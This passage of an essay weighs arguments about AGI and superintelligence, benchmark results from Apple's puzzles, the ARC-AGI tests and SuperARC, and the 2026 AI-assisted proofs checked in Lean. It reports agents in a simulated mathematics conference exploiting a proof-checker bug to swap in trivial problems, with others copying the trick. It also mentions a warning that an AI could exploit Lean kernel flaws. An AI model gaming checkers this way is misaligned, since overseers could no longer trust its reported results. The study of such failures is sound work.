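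The jump could be larger if AI's weaknesses in different fields have a common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a single algorithmic invention might let AI learn from experience about as efficiently as a person, while keeping its ability to read and memorise the whole internet. Such a system might never go through a stage where it resembles an ordinary person. They add that it might instead take four more breakthroughs, and that nobody knows how many are needed.

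The critics reasonably reply to the ten-field example that a system becomes a superintelligence only when it surpasses humans in nearly all the fields, so the date depends on the slowest ones. If those fields are slow because they need general reasoning, they could stay slow for decades. Uneven progress shortens the interval between AGI and superintelligence, but perhaps mostly by delaying AGI.

Some critics would also dispute the superhuman half. An essay in Persuasion criticising the case for banning superintelligence points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a passing score doesn't show that a machine can practise law. The essay also argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that comparing machines with people is futile. Anyone who accepts this must also give up the prematurity argument, because saying that machines have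 not yet reached the human level requires such a comparison.

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, raises a more interesting doubt, which he calls the abstraction barrier. Models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts, so their superhuman results might come only from speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They find it highly improbable that it would reason its way to general relativity.

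It probably wouldn't, but neither would almost anyone who has ever lived, and ordinary people are the standard for general reasoning. The thought experiment is therefore a better test of superintelligence. If the barrier is real, a long time could pass between the first machine that reasons as well as most people and the first that can do what a whole scientific field does, and general reasoning would come first, as the critics expect.

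### Many copies of one ordinary mind

Developers can copy an AI system exactly, including whatever it has learned, and run as many copies as they have computers for. Genewein and colleagues argue that if millions of human-level systems ran at many times human speed, it would be hard to deny that together they had reached superintelligence, even though no single copy was a genius. They cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AI instances could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, one copy would become about 15,600 in three years, close to the tens of thousands of experts in DeepMind's definition.

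But those are meant to be experts, and AGI as DeepMind defines it is only as good as the median person on most tasks. Twenty thousand people with no training in physics would not do the work of twenty thousand physicists, however well they cooperated. The argument from copies works only if each copy is much better than the median person at the task, so it relies on the system's abilities being uneven, as in the previous example.

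Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,001 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently. The majority is then almost certain to be right. If 1,001 copies all reason the same way and give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, as often as one copy. The accuracy of a majority of real copies would fall somewhere in between, because developers can give them different instructions and material. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to diversity through specialisation. They regard it as an open question how far a homogeneous group of language models can get the benefits of diversity.

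They also describe a simulated mathematics conference that shows how errors can spread. Agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures, and one discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others quickly copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. The organisers of a real conference could have expelled them, so part of this weakness is institutional and may be fixable.

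Even if the copies worked well together, general reasoning would still have come first, because each copy has to be at human level already. A critic can fairly say that this concedes the premise. But there would be no long wait afterwards, because once one human-level system existed, the next step would mostly be to buy computers and organise the copies. It would therefore be odd to insist that nobody think about superintelligence until then.

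### A machine that is good only at AI research

The remaining possibility, which contradicts the argument more directly, is that a system excellent at designing AI but poor at most other things could invent the missing general reasoning for its successor. Good's intelligence explosion could begin with such a machine. Genewein and colleagues list help from systems below the level of AGI as something that could offset the shortcomings of today's methods. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model helps to search for better programs, has already found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that makes up much of the computation in running a neural network.

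Newport calls the claim that a slightly smarter AI will build the next one "a rhetorical sleight-of-hand". He argues that it only moves the unexplained step, since nobody knows how to build the AI that starts the process. He also wrote that the best coding models of the time struggled to produce anything more advanced than simple demonstrations.

That evidence quickly became outdated. Genewein and colleagues' examples of AI work in 2026 include converting Bun, a software tool with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But the AI had a working program to copy, whereas Newport was asking for machines that can build entirely new, cutting-edge systems.

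Critics can also question whether AI research is a narrow skill. A program can score a method of multiplying matrices by counting the steps, but there is no comparable score for general reasoning. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. They think it could make self-improvement stall or degenerate, because a system without a good measure will optimise whatever imperfect test it has. Deciding that a test no longer measures what it should, and thinking of a better one, looks a lot like general reasoning.

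This argument would be decisive if the narrow system had to work alone. But people can supply that judgement while the machine does the rest, as they do now, and human researchers have made much progress without a satisfactory measure of intelligence. So people and a narrow machine could take the decisive step together before any machine could reason generally. It is much harder to say how quickly they would get there.

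### Domain-specific superintelligence as a rival aim

If general reasoning is the obstacle, one response is to choose a goal that doesn't need it. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose domain-specific superintelligence, a model that is superhuman within one field. They argue that language models reason deeply only in areas such as mathematics and programming, where people had already built rigorous systems of concepts. They plan to build such systems for other fields.

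In medicine, for example, developers would construct a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them, then generate exercises from it to train a small language model. For a question about diabetic kidney disease, a coordinating model would split the problem among specialist models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs. It would also set their order, since the drug model may need information about kidney function before it can assess what is safe. A last stage would check the combined answer against clinical guidelines.

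Belova and colleagues are partly concerned with energy. They estimate that a laptop uses about 3 joules, or roughly 0.001 watt-hours, to answer a short prompt. One benchmark estimates that a long query to a large reasoning model in a data centre uses 29 watt-hours. They warn that the two tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

They want developers to choose the model with the highest value of

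performance in the domain ÷ (energy used + λ × cost),

where λ sets how much cost counts. They describe the aim as sufficiency: a model should match or exceed experts in its field, cheaply. But the formula contains no minimum standard. A model that scores 0.9 with a denominator of 10 gets 0.09, while a model that scores 0.6 with a denominator of 1 gets 0.6 and wins easily, even if experts score 0.8. To express what Belova and colleagues seem to mean, the formula would have to exclude any model below expert level before comparing the rest.

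Superintelligence in a single field is hard to call a premature goal. AlphaFold already meets a version of it, and a goal for one field can be specific enough to satisfy much of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for. But it is narrower than DeepMind's definition, and it doesn't address the aim of companies that want a system able to do everything.

Belova and colleagues claim that a growing society of specialists would approach the breadth of AGI and make a single general model redundant. If they are right, this would be another way to reach broad superintelligence without first building one machine that reasons like a person. But when a problem fits none of the specialists, or when two of them disagree for reasons that no guideline covers, the coordinator has to work out what to do, and that requires the general reasoning the design was supposed to avoid. The society might therefore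 do very well on combinations of familiar problems and badly on new ones.

### Premature to build and premature to prepare for

The scientist in Newport's analogy was giving a talk about fences, not trying to clone anything. The analogy is therefore aimed at people who prepare for superintelligence, and the case against preparing needs more than the claim that nobody can build it yet.

A safety researcher made this point in the comments under Newport's post. He agreed that language models are not on the path to superintelligence and that it is not coming within five years, but he changed the analogy to match the AI industry. Suppose tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, almost everyone agreed that it would work eventually, and the sceptics said it would take fifteen years instead of five. He wrote that people should then certainly be giving talks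 on electric fences. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 50%, and noted that people routinely plan that far ahead for retirement and infrastructure.

Another commenter gave such forecasts little weight, since experts had also expected self-driving cars to spread rapidly by the 2020s. This commenter supported a global ban on superintelligence but opposed a ban on stronger language models. Only the second ban would take away something people are close to having, so the distinction seems sensible. Research, draft treaties and other preparations that demand little are worth making for an event that may be decades off, but more demanding measures need better evidence that it is near.

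Yudkowsky and Soares want AI research itself to end, but they don't claim that today's chatbots reason generally. In 2025 they thought it was reasonable to guess that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was less general at reasoning than a human child. They argue that AI will at some point acquire whatever lets people, unlike chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and will then surpass people. This argument doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is "really" a general intelligence.

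This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the present weakness of chatbots settles the matter, but it doesn't establish when superintelligence might arrive, and the case for stopping research now depends heavily on the timing. Newport says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody convinces him that cloning is close. In AI, a demonstration of general reasoning would be an obvious sign to wait for. Waiting for it is safe only if superintelligence comes long enough afterwards for people to put safeguards in place, and they may have very little time if the first general system is already superhuman at half of all tasks.

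## What tests of general reasoning show about current systems

Whether a machine has shown general reasoning depends on what counts as a demonstration, and researchers have built several candidate tests. Machines did badly on most of them at first and have since passed some. People have disputed nearly every result, usually over whether it reflected the model's ability or the conditions of the test.

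### Apple's puzzles

A well-known negative result comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the problems in training. They noticed that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse. Leaked 2024 problems would explain that. So they turned to four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step:

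- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a line swap sides, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
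- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning steps, and OpenAI's o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt didn't help.

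Compounding errors could explain part of why models fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as discs are added. Ten discs need 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and one mistake ruins the attempt, it succeeds about 36% of the time (0.999^1023). With five discs (31 moves) it succeeds 97% of the time, and with twelve (4,095 moves) under 2%. A model that knew the method perfectly and rarely slipped would therefore seem to lose its ability as the stack grew, and telling it the method wouldn't help.

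But slips at a constant rate don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, yet failed before move 50 with twelve discs. At the error rate above, a failure that early would happen only 5% of the time. The same model solved the five-disc puzzle almost perfectly but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the models were relying on familiarity, which matters more for general reasoning than a slip late in a long solution.

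Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, and that the Apple team had marked every attempt at those cases as a failure. This is a clear error in the study, but correcting it doesn't remove the collapse, because the models were already failing on three pairs, which is solvable.

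Lawsen also argues that the models ran into limits on answer length. At about 10 tokens a move, twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the limit. But most models collapsed before nine discs, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models ended their answers before they had to. In one transcript, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

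Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen discs. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could have worked it out, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. On balance, the Apple study showed much less than its title suggests. It found that the models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of steps and worse at less familiar puzzles.

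*LEAD* (2026) returns to Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the method supplied, and separates choosing the wrong move from writing down the wrong position after a correct one. In one condition the model sees its whole history, and in another it sees only the current position and makes a single move. Comparing the two helps to distinguish a model that can't choose a move from one that loses track of the position. The subtitle refers to a "no-recovery bottleneck", and recovery matters in the calculation above because a model that noticed and undid its errors would do much better than 36%.

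Visual puzzles from 2026 show a similar decline. *MentisOculi* (February 2026) tested models on problems such as folding paper and sliding blocks out of the way. Accuracy fell with difficulty and was below chance at the hardest of five levels. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) tested models on 125 interactive spatial puzzles. Raising the reasoning effort helped only some of the four models tested at every setting. Among ten models compared at the same setting, the stronger ones didn't write more reasoning overall, but they used a larger share of it on the hard puzzles.

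### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Factual knowledge doesn't help, and each task has its own rule, so a solver can't memorise the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that people solve these tasks in about 30 seconds on average. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules, and its tasks take people about five minutes.

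| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | |
| 2024 | Best competition result | 53.5% | |
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | Competition winner | | 24% |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | | 85.0% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the competitions use a different hidden set of tasks and limit computing power. The 2020 winner tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats any score below 5% as noise, so the best reasoning models effectively scored zero in May 2025. About a year later, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 reached 85% at $1.87 a task, while the previous leader cost $13.62 a task for almost the same score. The Opus 5 figures are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*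 (2026).

The foundation gives most of the credit to test-time reasoning, since base models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. It also suspects that developers trained their models on similar tasks, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given the grids as arrays of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The model had clearly been trained on ARC data, but nobody outside Google can tell how much of its score depended on that.

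The foundation concludes that these models reason well only where they have enough background knowledge and where training could check their answers exactly. It says human reasoning, by contrast, doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. This overstates the difference, because people also reason better about subjects they know. Still, few people need thousands of practice grids before they can do an ARC puzzle.

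### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the grids with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately different in kind.

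The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the testers divide a human action count by the machine's and square the result. If people need 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game, so a machine that matches human efficiency on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 6/15, or 40%. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 62.7% of the games.

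The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for the number of actions comes only from players who completed the level.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reposts an ARC Prize announcement that put the next leader, Claude Opus 4.8, at 1.5% around the start of June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic didn't explain the jump. The article calls targeted training a plausible cause.

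By then the dispute was about the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The foundation had at first refused to report official scores for models that used one. It had seen a harness built at Duke raise Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at 0% on another. The first result suggests that human designers had supplied much of the strategy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness into which the foundation built as much human intelligence as it could.

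OpenAI objected instead to the official test setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A model could see recent moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

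In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, in both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the same private games at every level of reasoning effort, including these:

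| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory affected the score much more than effort did. Even with effort set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, though there should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting. Much of the gain presumably came from better handling of the game's history.

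The Standard score is better for comparing companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many outlets, including The Next Web, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's Standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. But the adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do. The adapter keeps Astra's reasoning and summarises a long record, which reveals nothing about the games, unlike a harness with built-in strategies. The lower Standard score still shows that Astra is not very good at deciding what to write down for itself.

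Even 62.7% may be better than it looks. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is consistent with many testers not finishing.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could win. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

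### SuperARC

The ARC tests compare machines with people. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, June 2026), is meant to test for superintelligence without depending on people at all. Like Legg and Hutter, they start from the shortest program that produces a given output. Given 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, a system that answers "the squares" has found a short description that also predicts 36, while one that answers with a program that prints those five numbers has found no pattern.

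The team estimates the length of the shortest program by running a very large number of small programs and seeing which sequences they produce. The test includes predicting the next digit, finding a formula and writing code. Its sequences can get harder without limit, which makes the test difficult to train for.

Current systems did poorly when asked to predict sequences or find ways to produce them. Of three models built to predict time series, one got 70% of the final digits right in binary sequences with a hidden recursive rule, and the other two barely reached 50%, which is what guessing would give. Chatbots produced longer and clumsier formulas as the sequences became more complex, and sometimes repeated the sequence instead. Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 did relatively well at finding several different ways to produce a sequence, while models from Meta and Mistral did worse.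 The team found that newer versions often did worse than older ones. *Ingest*, a set of notes on the preprint, gives overall scores of 0.007 to 0.042 for the leading language models and a perfect 1.000 for the team's own method.

That last comparison is hard to take at face value because the team used its own method as the gold standard in at least the digit test. For a short sequence with no pattern, the shortest program may well be the one that prints it, so printing a sequence is not always a failure. The journal received the paper in June 2025, so the models it names, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind those of late 2026.

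Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well on their tests, so a low score can't show that a model reasons worse than an ordinary person. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* presents the result as showing that leading language models are still far from AGI. The drops in score from older to newer models are more informative. If a newer model is better at coding and mathematics but worse at finding the rule behind a sequence, its developer probably improved particular skills and not a single underlying ability.

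### A profile in ten parts

Astra's results set off a familiar argument about whether AGI has arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, and that Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. The year before, Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", a higher bar than matching a typical person. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard theory of human intelligence, and makes each worth up to 10 points.

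| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storage because it couldn't reliably retain new material, such as the plot of a story from the day before. It also got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), none of the 2 for visual reasoning and none for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

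Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, which allow a system with no lasting memory to make up the points on speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric averages instead, so that a zero in one ability sharply lowers the overall score. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average is about 44%. The geometric average is about 2%, and it would be zero except that the calculation apparently replaces the 0% with a tiny number. The same calculation across all ten abilities would give GPT-5 about 15% instead of 57%, or zero without that substitution. That seems too harsh, because a person with severe amnesia can't store new memories either but may still reason well.

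As of August 2026, the project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. New scores would probably be higher, since ARC-AGI-3 demands much more adaptation than a card-sorting game. The storage score would depend on a judgement like the one about harnesses. Reynolds thinks models use long context windows and searches of saved text to "fake persistence". But people also keep diaries, so it is not obvious how much of this counts as cheating.

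### What is still missing

Claims about what models can't do go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gave finishing Pokémon as an example of something that children can do and frontier models can't. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed. Inferring a rule from a few grids and working out a small unfamiliar game are no longer good examples either, and the mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to claim that models can't follow a long argument.

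Continual learning is still missing. Astra keeps its reasoning for only one game, and nothing it learns there changes its parameters. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, it wrote small software libraries for particular games. Someone could save these for later use, but that would give Astra tools more than it would improve its own ability to play.

Learning from few examples is harder to assess. Astra needs fewer actions than people do, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, not the reasoning between them or the enormous amount of text and practice used to train the model. So current models can learn efficiently from a few examples while they work on a problem, if training has prepared them well. This doesn't show whether they can learn a skill as different from their training as driving is from a teenager's schoolwork, and LeCun's complaint about the 20 hours of practice still applies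 to such skills.

Reliability has improved less than peak performance. The Next Web cites a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis on which Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%. OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal test, but two Stanford researchers complained that the company hadn't published even the number of questions. Artificial Analysis also found Astra worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long documents and at banking support. Errors like these matter most in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, finishes a hundred-step job correctly only 37% of the time.

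*MentisOculi* and *TuringSpace* suggest that several models are still weak at spatial reasoning. None of the four main tests measures judgement about which problems are worth solving. Todd touches on this judgement when he lists original research and leading a company among the things human experts still do better.

### What a pass proves

Passing a test is good evidence that machines can do a task, but failing one is weaker evidence that they can't, as the unsolvable river crossings and the discarded reasoning both show. Anyone arguing from a failure should first check that the task is possible, that the model had access to its earlier reasoning, and that it still fails after a sensible change of format.

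It is much less clear what passing a reasoning test implies about other tasks. We expect a person who does well on one to do well elsewhere, because in people these abilities tend to go together. The University of Sydney (2026) published a warning against assuming the same of machines, on the grounds that a calculator can do sums quickly without understanding mathematics. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) had similarly argued that a system could solve ARC and still lack the other things that human problem-solving needs.

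Results from the ARC series suggest that a high score on one test doesn't establish general reasoning, because scores fell to almost nothing when the format changed. In May 2025 the same version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In spring 2026 models scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was around 1%. But each gap has closed faster than the one before. The first took more than five years, the second about one year, and the third about six months. Critics can argue that developers trained for a series of separate skills, while supporters can reply that a system that needs only six months to master each new kind of test is becoming general in practice.

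The ARC Prize Foundation has said since it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most work. A more convincing test would put a system in an unfamiliar job for several months, without retraining by its developer, and compare its progress with a new employee's.

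## The mathematical proofs of 2026 and what they say about reasoning

Research mathematics is a harder test of reasoning than a small video game. A problem may have gone unsolved for a century, so no developer can have trained a model on the answer, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the harness the model used. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a language model first solved a somewhat famous problem on 20 May 2026. Exactly six months later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

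### From May to November

The May result came from OpenAI. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat plane, and he conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's system found a counterexample. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* reports that mathematicians had been unable to settle the conjecture for decades.

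On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebraic geometry. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have since verified the result. It was another counterexample, which people can often check quickly because it is a single object with stated properties. In August the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge asked why AI tended to find counterexamples instead of proofs.

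The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can develop infinite values. In early September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had solved a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof-checking language Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof passed when people in the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built themselves. According to the magazine, mathematicians still dispute whether the proof answers the original question. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

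On 6 October OpenAI published several hundred results. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts that week. A month later, Mehta gave 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, and Understanding AI gives 706 "significant results". None explains the difference. The lowest figure may leave out minor papers, or OpenAI may have withdrawn some. Withdrawals would not be surprising, since Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several AI results without Lean certificates have needed retracting, though he knew of no retractions among those with certificates.

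### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and a standard formula estimates that count to within about 38,000. If Riemann was right, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a trillion is one million.

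Riemann stated this in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros should all have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts of the nontrivial zeros lie between 0 and 1. Aaronson mentions that by October AI had already proved that they lie within 3/8 of 1/2. He thinks this result has most of the implications for number theory that the full hypothesis has.

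Alpöge's method descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To bound how many points could satisfy an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated m times at each of those points. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most D/m points. With a degree of 1,000 and ten repeats, there are at most 100. You find repeated zeros by differentiating, but you can't differentiate a whole number, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

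*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's own account. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified problem, and he guided the search to a setting where they might work again. In that setting, a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, took the place of repeated zeros. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 lifts if X is a million. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November.

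This account is limited as evidence, partly because Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* cites a footnote in which he says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He also hasn't disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

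### What Lean can check and what it can't

Alpöge released only code in Lean, without an ordinary paper. A large part of Lean translates what the author wrote into very simple logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

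Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that Lean has accepted. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* goes through them for the Riemann proof:

1. Is the statement the right one? Lean confirms that the code proves the theorem written in the file, but it can't tell whether that theorem is the famous problem. Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. People had written it before he began, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe.
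2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove exactly that statement? Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's version and found no difference.
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Every checker accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in the hypothesis as an assumption.

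On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. The two organisations behind the software, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument.

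Aaronson warned on the day of the announcement that bugs in Lean's kernel had let people prove that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. But a false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have had to pass several differently written checkers. Some checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but those that had finished had found no errors. The certified result covers the classical hypothesis and its extension to a family called Dirichlet functions, but it doesn't automatically cover wider families.

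The proof's code runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Many articles add that a written version fills more than 250,000 pages, but that number comes from a footnote, which Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes: "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages." Alpöge later apologised for the joke, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

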